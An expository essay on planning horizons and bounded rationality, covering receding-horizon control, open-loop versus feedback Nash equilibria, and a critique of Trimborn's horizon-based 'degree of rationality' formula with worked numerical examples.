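# Planning horizon as a measure of bounded rationality, from receding-horizon control to AI agents

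## Planning ahead, planning again, and limited rationality

Model predictive control (MPC), or receding-horizon control, makes a long series of decisions by repeatedly solving a short planning problem. The controller plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, measures the system's new state, and plans again. Engineers use it to run chemical plants and robots. Economists know much the same procedure as rolling planning, and some of them think it describes how people with limited time, information or computing power make decisions. On this view, people cannot work out everything that will follow from a choice, so they plan the next stretch and leave the rest for later. Trimborn (2018), in *A Macroscopic Portfolio Model*, turned the length of that stretch into a "degree of rationality" between 0 and 1.

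### The control problem and the moving window

An optimal control problem starts from a system that changes over time and a decision-maker that can act on it. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment. The *action* (engineers say control input) is what the decision-maker picks at each step, and a known rule $f$ turns the current state and action into the next state. Each step carries a *running cost* $g$, and the final state may carry a *terminal cost* $h$. The problem is to find the actions $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that minimise

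$$h(x_T) + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g(x_k, u_k), \qquad \text{where } x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, and $T$ is the task length, the full period over which results count. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a race car as an example. The car's state is its position and heading, and its actions are speed and steering angle. It must stay on the track, and the cost is the time it takes to finish the lap.

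An *open-loop* solution is a schedule that fixes every later action in advance, based only on the starting state. A *feedback* (or closed-loop) solution is a rule that gives an action for whatever state occurs. A schedule takes less computation but goes wrong as soon as something unexpected happens. A feedback rule can handle surprises, but finding the best one becomes intractable even for systems of moderate size. MPC is a compromise in which the controller computes only schedules but keeps computing new ones.

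Think of someone driving at night on an unlit road. She takes in her position, her speed and as much of the road as the headlights reach. For that stretch she settles how to steer and brake; its length is her *prediction horizon*. Then she carries out the first piece of the plan, perhaps half a second of it, which is her *control horizon*. By now the beam has moved forward and lit some new road, so she drops what remains of the old plan and makes another. In the version that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a planner with a prediction horizon of $p$ steps computes $p$ actions, applies one, and throws the other $p-1$ away. (Trimborn's description allows a longer control horizon, up to the whole of the prediction horizon.)

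Discarding most of each plan lets the planner use new measurements. It also avoids an odd consequence of short plans. A planner that looks only $p$ periods ahead would want to sell all its assets by the last period, since nothing afterwards counts. Grüne, Semmler and Stieler (2015), in *Using nonlinear model predictive control for dynamic decision problems in economics*, point out that a planner that carries out only the first step of each plan is always $p-1$ periods away from that final sell-off, and so never reaches it.

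The headlights can still be too short. Suppose the driver is travelling at 30 metres per second and her brakes slow her by 6 metres per second every second. She needs 75 metres to stop. If the beam reaches 60 metres and a fallen tree appears at the edge of it, she hits the tree, even though every plan she made was the best one for the road she could see. Gammelli and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a car brakes too late because its horizon is too short and reaches a state from which no acceptable plan exists. At 25 metres per second she would need about 52 metres, and the same headlights would be enough. She could also make sure she never drives too fast to stop within the beam. Control engineers do something similar when they restrict the states in which a plan may end, or when they add a *terminal value*, a number assigned to the final state of the window to stand in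 for everything after it. Whether a horizon is long enough therefore depends on the system and on what the planner assumes about the part it cannot see.

The usual reason for not planning to the end is that it takes too much computation. Gammelli and colleagues trace model predictive control (MPC) to the chemical industry of the 1970s, where processes ran slowly enough for the computers of the day to finish each plan in time. Computers are much faster now, but computation still limits how far ahead controllers can plan. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a greenhouse controller with a prediction horizon of around an hour, far shorter than the period over which the results matter, because simulating the greenhouse inside the optimisation takes so much computation.

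### Several players, one state

In a *dynamic game*, unlike the driver's problem, several players act on a shared state, and each player's costs depend on how that state changes. Trimborn's model treats a stock market as a dynamic game. Each investor shifts money between bonds and stocks, the average of these shifts moves the stock price, and the price changes everybody's wealth. No investor can find a best plan without knowing what the others will do.

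The usual way out is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If $J^i$ is the total cost to player $i$, $\gamma^i$ is that player's strategy and $\gamma^{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, the starred strategies form an equilibrium when

$$J^i(\gamma^{i*}, \gamma^{-i*}) \le J^i(\gamma^i, \gamma^{-i*})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $\gamma^i$ open to that player.

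A player's possible strategies depend on what the player can observe. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022), which treats the climate policies of the world's regions as a dynamic game, describes two extremes. With open-loop strategies, each region knows the starting state and fixes all its decisions at time zero, while with feedback strategies, each region chooses according to the current state. Both kinds of strategy produce the same path for a single decision-maker in a world without surprises. Rowold (2023), in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios*, notes that with several players the two paths can differ even when nothing unpredictable happens.

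In a small example, two farms share a pond that holds one unit of pollution. Each can remove some in spring and some in autumn. Removing an amount $a$ costs a farm $a^2$, and an amount $r$ left at the end of the year costs each farm $r^2$.

Suppose first that both farms commit in January. In equilibrium each removes 0.2 in spring and 0.2 in autumn, which leaves 0.2 in the pond. Taking its neighbour's total of 0.4 as given, each farm has 0.6 to divide among spring removal, autumn removal and what stays in the pond. The sum of the three squares is smallest when the parts are equal, so each farm pays 3 × 0.04 = 0.12.

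Now let the farms look at the pond again before they choose their autumn amounts. Whatever they find there, the autumn equilibrium is for each to remove a third of it. In spring, then, each farm can foresee that if it leaves a little more pollution behind, its neighbour will clear a third of the extra. Both slacken. Each removes about 0.154 in spring and 0.231 in autumn, 0.231 remains, and each pays about 0.130. Both farms planned to the very end in both versions, and the extra information left both of them worse off. (A farm with the pond to itself would remove a third in spring and a third in autumn, whether it committed in January or not.)

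Open-loop and feedback equilibria also differ outside the pond example. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) reports that they often diverge greatly in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Feedback equilibria are also usually much harder to compute. In games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, according to *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026), finding an open-loop equilibrium means solving one optimisation problem per player, whereas finding a feedback equilibrium means solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one for each time step. Anyone who puts "the Nash equilibrium" at the top of a scale of rationality therefore has to choose between the two kinds, and Trimborn chose the open-loop one.

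In discussions of planning horizons, a myopic agent is one that optimises only the current step, whatever it knows about other players. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) uses the word differently. It calls open-loop behaviour "more myopic" than feedback behaviour because the players leave out how others will react to a changing state. An open-loop player may well plan to the end of the game, so it need not be myopic in the first sense.

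### Simon's bounded rationality

Most of the history behind Trimborn's word "rationality" goes back to Herbert Simon. In the mid-1930s, Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. Two agencies shared the work and broadly agreed about its purpose, yet they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and supervised play. According to economics textbooks, managers should balance the marginal returns on the two. Simon concluded that the managers did not do this because nobody had any way to measure those returns.

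Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what the classical model of choice requires. The decision-maker must know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how it values those consequences now and in future, and have one consistent scale on which to compare them. Simon calls rationality *bounded* "when it falls short of omniscience." In his account, people instead search for alternatives and stop at the first one that meets some level of aspiration, which he called *satisficing*.

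Chess was a favourite illustration of limited rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats Simon's remark that solving chess exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so every player has to simplify the problem. Simon and Schaeffer (1992), in *The game of chess*, describe good play as making the most of limited computing power, which might mean following a few lines of play a long way or looking briefly at a great many. Two players could therefore do the same amount of thinking but have quite different horizons.

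Simon distinguished decision-makers who find the optimum for a simplified world from those who find something satisfactory in a more realistic one, and thought that neither approach was better in general. A planner with a short window, as in MPC, looks like the first sort, because it optimises, exactly or nearly so, a shortened version of the real problem. Simon had also worked on a related method with Holt, Modigliani and Muth, in a study of a firm that smooths its production when demand fluctuates. They simplified the costs rather than the horizon, assuming that all costs were quadratic, which made the best decision rule linear and easy to compute.

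Grüne and colleagues interpret the gap between the infinite-horizon solution and the MPC solution as the result of agents deciding with only part of the information. They connect this to work by the economist Christopher Sims, in which agents lack information or respond imprecisely to the information they have. But a cut-off horizon and imprecise responses lead to different errors. An agent with a cut-off horizon makes the same mistake every time it meets the same situation, while an agent whose choices are noisy may see the whole future and still occasionally pick the second-best action.

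Another family of models limits how far players reason about one another. In *level-k* thinking, a level-0 player follows some naive strategy, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. This limit applies even in a game that lasts a single move.

Limiting how far ahead a player plans can also limit how deeply she reasons about other players. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, study players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, with one move as the myopic case. A player who searches two moves ahead has room in her search tree for only one move of look-ahead by her opponent. She therefore plans as if her opponent were more short-sighted than she is, and her forecast can be wrong if the opponent also searches two moves ahead.

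This matters for anyone who sees only the behaviour. If the driver ends up in the ditch, her headlights may have been too weak, her foot may have slipped, or she may have expected an oncoming car to give way.

### Cutting off is different from discounting

People often call an agent short-sighted when they mean that it cares little about the future. Economists model this with a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\beta^k$. A prediction horizon instead stops the sum of discounted rewards early. Grüne and colleagues stress that in the standard set-up, this truncation leaves the discount factor, the rewards and the dynamics unchanged.

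With $\beta = 0.95$, a discounting agent with no cut-off gives a reward at step 10 a weight of $0.95^{10}$, about 0.6. A planner truncated to a ten-step window, from step 0 to step 9, gives it a weight of zero unless a terminal value accounts for it. At step 50 the discounting agent's weight is only about 0.08, but a reward of 1,000 is still worth 77 today, enough to justify some sacrifice now. Without a terminal value, no reward at step 50, however large, affects the truncated planner's first move. Steep discounting can come close to a cut-off (with $\beta = 0.5$ the weight at step 10 is about 0.001), but a large enough reward can still change the discounting agent's choice.

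The two agents also differ in whether their choices change over time. If both agents can choose either 100 at step 8 or 200 at step 12, the discounter prefers the 200 from the start and keeps preferring it as the dates approach, because the relative weight of the two dates stays the same. The truncated planner first pursues the 100, because that is the only reward in its window. Three steps later the 200 enters its window, and the planner switches to it if it still can.

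Discounting is part of an agent's preferences, while the planning window is part of how it works out how to satisfy them. An impatient agent that takes a smaller, earlier reward over a larger, later one may be serving its own goals perfectly well, but a patient agent that does so because the larger reward lay outside its window has made a mistake given its own goals. Only the patient agent's choice shows a failure of rationality that can be measured.

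The length of the planning window is a convenient candidate for measuring rationality because it is a single number, ranging from one step to the whole task, and anyone can read it from an engineered controller's settings. But the driver's 60 metres of light were enough at one speed and fatal at another, so the length of the window may not show how rational an agent is.

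## Computing a degree of rationality from the horizon

Trimborn's degree of rationality comes from a stock market model. Economists who simulate markets usually give investors simple trading rules, such as buying whatever has recently risen in price, and often leave unclear how those rules relate to rational choice. Trimborn set out to derive such rules from an optimisation problem. In the resulting model, investors who solve the whole problem are fully rational, those who look only one step ahead follow the simple rules, and the degree of rationality measures where other investors fall between the two.

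### Investors, bonds and a moving price

Each of $N$ investors holds wealth $x_i$ in stocks and $y_i$ in bonds, and cannot go into debt. Bonds pay a fixed interest rate $r$. Stocks pay a dividend $D$ and also gain or lose value as their price $S$ moves. An investor's only decision is $u_i$, the rate at which she moves money from bonds into stocks (a negative $u_i$ means that she is selling stocks). With a dot for the rate of change over time, her two holdings follow

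$$\dot x_i = \frac{\dot S + D}{S}\,x_i + u_i, \qquad \dot y_i = r\,y_i - u_i.$$

The average of everyone's decisions drives the price:

$$\dot S = \kappa \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j\right) S.$$

The price rises when investors are buying on average, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly it responds. This relaxes the textbook law that supply equals demand, because excess demand raises the price gradually instead of disappearing at once.

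Each investor tries to make her total cost over the whole period as small as possible:

$$\int_0^T \left(\frac{\mu}{2}\,u_i^2 + \Psi_i\right) dt.$$

The term with $u_i^2$ is a trading cost. Moving money twice as fast costs four times as much, so spreading a large shift over time is cheaper. $\Psi_i$ is the cost of holding the wrong asset, which depends on $K$, the investor's estimate of how much more stocks will return than bonds. When $K$ is positive, $\Psi_i = K y_i^2/2$, and when $K$ is negative, $\Psi_i = |K|\,x_i^2/2$. An investor with 20 in bonds who expects stocks to beat bonds by 0.03 per unit of time has a $\Psi_i$ of 0.03 × 400 / 2 = 6, compared with 1.5 for an investor with the same expectation and 10 in bonds.

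### Four definitions

Trimborn defines a *rational agent* as any agent that computes the game's exact open-loop Nash equilibrium over the full period from 0 to $T$, and a *bounded rational agent* as any agent that computes a numerical approximation of it. Trimborn argues that full rationality is unrealistic on computational grounds alone, since solving the system of linked optimisation problems takes a great deal of computation when there are many investors.

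Both definitions are a little odd. The definition of a rational agent applies to one agent at a time, but an equilibrium is a property of a whole set of strategies. Suppose that 99 out of 100 investors look one step ahead and the last one computes the full equilibrium. Her strategy is the best reply to 99 investors who also play the full equilibrium, but the others in her market don't. She might well do better by predicting what they will actually do. The definition of a bounded rational agent is very broad, covering both a crude guess and a calculation correct to ten decimal places.

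The fourth definition narrows this down by fixing the method of approximation, which is MPC. Divide the period into $M$ steps of length $\Delta t$, so that $T = M\Delta t$, and let the investor hold $u_i$ constant within each step. Her prediction horizon is $p$ steps, or $T_P = p\,\Delta t$ in units of time. Trimborn defines her degree of rationality as

$$\theta = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{T} - \frac{T_P}{\Delta t\,T}\right).$$

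Since $T_P/\Delta t$ is simply $p$, this reduces to

$$\theta = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{p-1}{T}\right).$$

An investor who looks one step ahead gets $\theta = 0$, and $\theta$ rises with every further step. (The version of May 2018 has the scale the other way up. It defines "boundedness" as the exponential itself, so that the one-step investor scores 1 and the rational agent 0. Anyone comparing values of $\theta$ should check which version they come from.)

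*Portfolio Optimization and Model Predictive Control* (Trimborn, Pareschi and Frank, 2019, first released in 2017) had already linked MPC to limited rationality. It put nearly the same investors into nearly the same market and described MPC as a bridge between rational and boundedly rational agents. But all its investors plan over a single step, so the model needed no scale of rationality. (The paper distinguishes "long-term" investors from high-frequency traders, but only by whether they react to the average market price or to the prices of individual brokers. Both plan equally far ahead.) The model also adds random noise to each investor's decision after she has optimised, to represent departures from her best choice. The later formula for $\theta$ does not include such noise.

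### What the formula gives

For a task that lasts $T = 100$ days, the table gives $\theta$ for four lengths of look-ahead, first for investors who plan in steps of one day and then for those who plan in steps of a tenth of a day.

| Look-ahead (days) | $p$ when $\Delta t = 1$ | $\theta$ when $\Delta t = 1$ | $p$ when $\Delta t = 0.1$ | $\theta$ when $\Delta t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.086 |
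| 10 | 10 | 0.086 | 100 | 0.628 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.387 | 500 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.628 | 1,000 | 1.000 (rounded) |

With daily steps, an investor who plans to the end of the task scores 0.628, which is strange because 1 is supposed to mean full rationality. Making the task longer barely raises the score. A planner whose horizon covers the whole task has $p = T/\Delta t$ and therefore scores $1 - \exp(1/T - 1/\Delta t)$. For $\Delta t = 1$, this stays below $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632, however long the task is.

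Trimborn says that an agent reaches the rational end of the scale only if $T_P = T$ and $\Delta t$ also goes to zero. The second condition makes some sense, because a planner that can change course only once a day is not quite solving the continuous problem. But as $\Delta t$ goes to zero, $p$ grows without limit for any fixed look-ahead, so $\theta$ goes to 1 whether or not $T_P = T$. An investor who sees one day into the 100-day task and plans in steps of a thousandth of a day (about a minute and a half) has $p = 1{,}000$ and scores 0.99995, the same as the investor in the bottom right corner of the table, who sees all 100 days.

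The ten-day row shows the same problem at ordinary step sizes, where one investor scores 0.086 and another with the same horizon scores 0.628. Trimborn points out that MPC makes both a discretisation error, from dividing time into steps, and a prediction error, from ignoring what happens beyond the horizon. The formula merges them in a way that is hard to defend, because halving the time step has the same effect on $\theta$ as doubling the look-ahead. It can even rank investors in the wrong order. Someone who looks 20 days ahead in daily steps scores 0.173, while someone who looks five days ahead in steps of a tenth of a day scores 0.387.

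Then there are the units. The exponent $-(p-1)/T$ is a pure number divided by a time, so its value depends on what one measures time in. Take the investor who decides once a day and looks ten days ahead, and change nothing about her except the clock:

- in days, $T = 100$ and $\theta = 0.086$;
- in hours, $T = 2{,}400$ and $\theta = 0.004$;
- in weeks, $T$ is about 14.3 and $\theta = 0.467$.

If time is measured in hours, even an investor who sees all 100 days scores only 0.040. Elsewhere, Trimborn uses units to argue that the trading-cost parameter $\mu$ must be a time, but the exponent of $\theta$ would fail the same check.

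The paper's own simulation settings give an extreme case. The simulations use $\Delta t = 0.0001$ and run to time 3, which makes 30,000 steps. Trimborn suggests reading one step as a trading day, so the whole run covers about 120 years. If that run is the task, an investor who looks two trading days ahead already has $\theta = 1 - e^{-1/3} = 0.283$. An investor who looks ten trading days ahead has $\theta = 1 - e^{-3} = 0.950$, near the top of the scale, although she sees only one three-thousandth of the run. Measuring time in trading days instead, with $T = 30{,}000$ and $\Delta t = 1$, gives the same ten-day investor $\theta = 0.0003$.

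A plain fraction would avoid most of these problems. With $M = T/\Delta t$ steps in the task, $(p-1)/(M-1)$ is 0 for the one-step planner and 1 for the planner that sees the whole task, whatever the units. For the four daily-step investors in the table, it gives 0, 0.091, 0.495 and 1. Changing the time step from 1 to 0.1 raises the ten-day investor's value only from 0.091 to 0.099. Nothing in the market model requires the exponential, and the fraction seems better in every respect for measuring only how much of the task a planner sees.

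Neither formula includes payoffs, and changing the units does not fix that. Suppose a baker decides each morning how many loaves to bake and throws away any left at night. Because nothing carries over, she makes the same choices whether she looks one day ahead or 100, but her $\theta$ is 0 with the shorter horizon and 0.628 with the longer one. Now suppose that anyone who pays a small fee on day 1 wins a large prize on day 100. On day 1, a planner with a 99-day window and no terminal value does not see the prize and keeps the fee. A planner with a 100-day window pays the fee and wins the prize, but its score is almost the same, 0.628 compared with 0.625.

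### What the investors still do inside the window

A score computed from $p$ and $T$ also leaves out how the investor plans within her window, and Trimborn had to make several choices about that.

One choice is to set the control horizon equal to the prediction horizon. Trimborn uses "control horizon" for the period over which the planner chooses actions, so setting the two equal lets the investor choose her trades throughout the prediction window. (Some engineers shorten the control horizon to save computation and hold the action constant for the rest of the window.) The formula does not include how much of the plan she carries out before she plans again. An investor who replans after every step gets the same $\theta$ as one who carries out all ten steps of a ten-step plan, although only the first can react to news during those ten steps.

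Another is to assign no terminal value at the end of the window. The calculation gives each of an investor's holdings, and the stock price, a *multiplier*, which measures how much her remaining cost would change if that quantity were slightly larger. Trimborn sets these multipliers to zero at the end of the window. This is correct at time $T$, because the model counts nothing that happens afterwards. At the end of a short window, it amounts to assuming that her portfolio at that point does not affect her later costs. An investor with a good estimate of those later costs could plan one step at a time and still trade much as a far-sighted one would, but her $\theta$ would be 0, the same as that of an investor with no estimate at all.

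The third choice matters most to the meaning of "rationality". Inside each window the investors still find a Nash equilibrium, which means solving all their problems together. Trimborn counts $7p$ equations per investor, seven for each step, covering her two holdings, the price, her decision and the three multipliers. A market of 1,000 investors who look ten steps ahead needs about 70,000 equations every time anyone replans. Shortening the window makes the system smaller, but the investors still play the shorter game perfectly.

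Real people with short horizons presumably also have trouble guessing what others will do. Simon, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanted a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the "access to information" and the computing capacities that organisms really have. In Trimborn's set-up, however, the one-step investor knows how the market works and what everyone else is about to do.

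The scale also leaves out mistaken beliefs. Every investor minimises a cost that includes the estimate $K$, however far ahead she looks. Trimborn passes $K$ through a psychological value function of the kind Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed, in which losses weigh more than gains. $K$ can also include the belief that a rising price will keep rising. An investor who solved the whole game exactly would be rational by definition, even if the cost she minimised were built on that belief.

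### Markets of one-step investors

Trimborn analyses and simulates market behaviour only for investors with $p = 1$, and so with $\theta = 0$, because the best decision can be written down by hand when the window is one step long.

Suppose that $K$ is positive and the market is very large. The multipliers are zero at the end of the window. One step earlier, the multiplier on bonds is $\Delta t\,K y_i$, since each extra unit in bonds adds $K y_i$ to the running cost for a time $\Delta t$. The investor raises her rate of trading until its marginal cost, $\mu u_i$, equals that amount. Trimborn sets $\mu = \nu\,\Delta t$ for some constant $\nu$, so the time step cancels and

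$$u_i = \frac{K y_i}{\nu}.$$

When $K$ is negative, the rule is $u_i = K x_i/\nu$, and the investor sells. With the paper's settings of $\nu = 5$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and 20 in bonds, an investor with $K = 0.03$ moves money into stocks at a rate of 0.12. If all investors do the same, the price grows at a rate of 0.012 per unit of time.

This is the sort of simple rule that Trimborn wanted to derive, in which investors move money towards whatever they expect to do better, in proportion to the expected difference. For a finite number of investors, the rule has extra terms for the effect of an investor's own trades on the price. Those terms shrink as the number of investors grows and vanish in the infinitely large market that Trimborn goes on to study. In that market, the Nash equilibrium inside the window makes almost no difference, because other investors affect an investor only through the price.

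Setting $\mu = \nu\,\Delta t$ makes trading cheaper as the time steps get shorter, if $\nu$ stays the same. Investors who plan on a finer grid are therefore playing a slightly different game, which is one more reason not to compare values of $\theta$ across different step lengths.

The market's behavior depends on how investors form $K$. Each investor combines two estimates. The *fundamentalist* estimate assumes that the price will return to a fundamental value, and the *chartist* estimate assumes that the current return will continue. In a simplified version that Trimborn solves by hand, the price converges exponentially fast to a steady level close to the fundamental value if investors use only fundamentalist estimates. If they use only chartist estimates, the price can rise or fall exponentially, in a boom or a crash. If they use a fixed mixture of the two, the price settles down.

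In the simulations, the mixture depends on which estimate is currently higher, and the price then moves in cycles. Some last about ten years, and Trimborn compares these to business cycles. The cycles lie below the fundamental value if investors give more weight to the lower of their two estimates, and above it if they give more weight to the higher.

Real stock markets do not move in perfectly regular cycles, so Trimborn also lets the fundamental value wander at random. The fundamental value's returns closely follow a bell curve, but the simulated stock price's returns have *fat tails*, meaning that very large moves are more common than under a bell curve. Real stock returns also have fat tails. Since the random input lacked them, the investors' trading must have produced the fat tails in the simulation.

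This is a good result for such a simple model, but it does not test $\theta$. Testing whether short-sightedness causes the booms and crashes would require running the same market with $p$ at 2, 10 or 100 to see whether they fade. Trimborn lists the effect of "increasing rationality" among possible extensions. The simulations instead vary the investors' psychology while $\theta$ stays at 0. Raising the investors' tolerance for risk makes the price swings smaller and can make the price settle at its fundamental value. The market can therefore be volatile or calm when $\theta$ is 0, and the paper gives no way to tell what it would look like at 0.5.

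### Ranking planners on one task

Despite these limits, $\theta$ still provides an ordering. When the task, its length, the time step and the units are fixed, $\theta$ increases with $p$. If one investor has a $\theta$ of 0.09 and another has 0.39 under those conditions, the second looks further ahead. This does not make her four times as rational, and a gain of 0.1 does not mean the same at the bottom of the scale as near the top. The ordering also concerns only look-ahead, and whether the investor who looks further does better depends on the payoffs.

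The score can rank planners on different tasks in the wrong order, even when the time step and the units are the same. With $\Delta t = 1$, a planner that sees all of a ten-step task scores 0.593, while one that sees only the first 950 steps of a 1,000-step task scores 0.613.

Within one task, then, $\theta$ carries the same information as $p$, and $p$ is easier to understand. Other economists and game theorists who limit foresight in large populations tend to state the number of steps or periods directly. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) gives its agents a horizon of $H$ steps, and *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses the term "N degrees of foresight", where N is a whole number of periods.

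Few people seem to have used or corrected the formula. Trimborn published the paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Mathematics and Financial Economics* in 2019, and the follow-up work went in other directions. *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling* (2019), which Trimborn co-wrote, describes bounded rationality in words, as a form of Simon's satisficing.

In *Microscopic Derivation of Mean Field Game Models*, Frank, Herty and Trimborn (2019) returned to games with very many players, partly because of a financial market model. They let the players observe the current state and solved for the feedback equilibrium instead of the open-loop one. The formula for $\theta$ does not distinguish between the two equilibria. The farms with the shared pond would get the same score under both, because they planned to the very end each time, even though they paid different amounts.

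## Choosing how to truncate the game

An agent that looks ten steps ahead in a game also has to make assumptions about the other players, during those ten steps and afterwards. Trimborn's investors assume that everyone else is solving the same short game and that nothing after it matters. Other modellers truncate their games differently, so two agents with the same prediction horizon can behave very differently.

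### Foreseeing the crowd

People leaving a crowded room have to guess where everyone else will go. *A Generalized Mean-Field Game Model for the Dynamics of Pedestrians* (Cristiani, De Santo and Menci, 2021) models this as a *mean field game*, which has so many players that no single one affects the crowd, so each responds only to the crowd's overall movement. In equilibrium, the players' choices produce the movement they all expect.

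In this model, people foresee the crowd's movement for θ units of time. This θ is unrelated to Trimborn's score, which uses the same letter. At θ = 0, people plan as if the crowd will stay where it is now, which is Hughes's model of crowds. When θ is a single time step, everyone looks one step ahead, and the model becomes a mean field game with instantaneous MPC. As θ goes to infinity, it becomes the full mean field game.

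For values in between, each person works out the crowd's equilibrium movement up to time θ and assumes that the crowd then freezes. She still plans her own route to the exit, so the window cuts off her forecast of other people but not her own costs. The room is one unit wide and people walk at a speed of about 1, so if the window cut off both, someone who plans only 0.15 ahead could not reach an exit 0.5 away within her plan. Unless she put some terminal value on being closer to the exit, every direction would look equally good to her.

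In one test, two groups of people are in a room with two exits along the same wall. With θ = 0, everyone heads for the nearer exit on the right until a jam forms there, then some turn back and cross to the left. With θ = 0.15, part of the smaller group goes left at once and others turn back later. With θ = 0.75, everyone who uses the left exit heads there from the start and gets out sooner than those who turn back in the other runs.

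Foreseeing other people is also separate from foreseeing changes to the building. In another test, the exit at the top of the room closes at time 0.48 and one opens at the bottom. Cristiani and colleagues need a second parameter for how early people learn of the change, and they set it to 0.24 regardless of θ.

Limited foresight took far more computing than full foresight. In a test with 600 time steps, a laptop solved the full game in just under five minutes, but took five hours with θ = 0.08 and almost ten hours with θ = 0.2. Limited foresight takes longer because the computer must solve a new game at every step instead of a single game. The crowd carries out only the first instant of each plan, and Cristiani and colleagues regret throwing away the rest of the calculations.

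This weakens the argument that full rationality is unrealistic because it takes too much computation. A short window saves work only if the short problems are so much easier that solving hundreds of them costs less than solving the long one once. (If something unexpected happens, of course, even people with full foresight have to plan again.)

### A new equilibrium at every step

*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* truncates the players' costs as well as their forecasts. At time $t$, the players solve the game that runs from $t$ to $t+H$, starting from the current distribution of the population. They look for a policy that is a best response when everyone else follows it, and carry out only its first step. The resulting distribution is the starting point for the next game, from $t+1$ to $t+1+H$. An observer sees only these first steps. Each belongs to an equilibrium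 of some short game, but together they need not form an equilibrium of any game.

The main definition adds up rewards from $t$ to $t+H$ inclusive, which makes $H+1$ steps, while a definition in the appendix sets the value at $t+H$ to zero and so counts only $H$. The difference hardly matters when $H$ is 50, but when $H$ is 1, the player is myopic only under the appendix definition.

As $H$ grows, the receding-horizon equilibrium approaches the ordinary one. In an experiment on a randomly generated game with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 time steps, players with longer horizons behaved more like players who saw the whole game. The experiment compared action probabilities, so it does not show how much reward the short-sighted players lost. Garcia (2004) proved that in games with discounting and bounded rewards, early equilibrium decisions are effectively independent of the distant part of the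 game. In such games, a long enough window should produce much the same first move as the whole game.

The equilibrium that a long window approaches depends on which kind the players solve for inside it. Suppose the two farms with the shared pond plan the whole year in January as an open-loop game, then plan again in autumn. They find as much in the pond as they expected, so the new plan repeats the old one, and each farm has the open-loop cost of 0.12 instead of the feedback cost of 0.130. Replanning does not lead them to the feedback equilibrium, because in January neither farm allowed for its neighbour's reaction. An engineer would still call this feedback, because the farms react to what they find.

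### Random errors

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players see the value of each action with some random error added, and choose whichever action looks best. Under one common assumption about the errors, they choose action $u$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(u)/\alpha)$, where $Q(u)$ is the action's value and $\alpha$, the "temperature", sets the size of the errors. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, a player picks the better one almost always when $\alpha = 0.1$, 73% of the time when $\alpha = 1$, and 52% of the time when $\alpha = 10$.

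*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* lets the horizon $H$ and the temperature $\alpha$ vary separately. Players approach the Nash equilibrium of the whole game only if $H$ is large and $\alpha$ is close to zero. When $\alpha$ is very high, players choose at random, however far ahead they can see.

The modeller also has to decide whether players expect their own later choices to be noisy. Suppose $\alpha = 5$, one action is worth 9, and another leads to a further choice between 10 and 0. The player will pick the 10 about 88% of the time. If she allows for this, she values the second action at 8.8, less than the first. If she expects to choose perfectly next time, she values it at 10. The paper defines an equilibrium for each assumption, and the two agree only when $\alpha$ is close to zero or very large.

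In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) assumes that players forecast the next few periods correctly, but that their assessment of the payoffs after that depends on their state of mind, which varies at random.

### Forecasts that come true

Jehiel's *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995) had already made correct forecasts its main idea. It studies two players who take turns forever. For every action she could take now, player $i$ forecasts the next $n_i$ moves, including her own. The number $n_i$ ranges from zero for a myopic player to infinity for a fully rational one. In a *limited forecast equilibrium*, each player chooses the action with the best average payoff over her forecast window, and all forecasts are correct, including those about what would follow actions that nobody takes. Such an equilibrium always exists if each player has a finite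 number of actions.

An MPC planner's forecasts, by contrast, can be wrong even about her own next move. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, gives an example with one person. She can stop now and receive 1, or continue and receive nothing for the moment. If she continues, she then has two options:

- option A pays 2, followed by a choice between losing 0.5 and losing 1;
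- option B pays 0, followed by a choice between gaining 2 and losing 1.

She can see one step beyond the current one, and she treats both choices at the step after that as equally likely.

At the start, an MPC planner calculates that continuing and then taking A is worth 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than stopping, so she continues. Now she can see the final choices. A is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and B is worth 2, so she takes B, although she had planned to take A.

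Jehiel's agent sees no further ahead than the planner, but she knows from playing the game before that she would take B, even if she cannot see why. She values continuing at 0.5, the average of 2 and −1, so she stops and takes the 1. The two agents have the same horizon and the same guess about what lies beyond it, but they make different first moves.

Jehiel justifies correct forecasts by arguing that a planner who kept playing this game would eventually notice that she never takes A. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) describes a similar learning process, in which players start with beliefs about various forecasting rules, give less weight to rules that fail, and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become very rare, play almost certainly settles into a limited forecast equilibrium.

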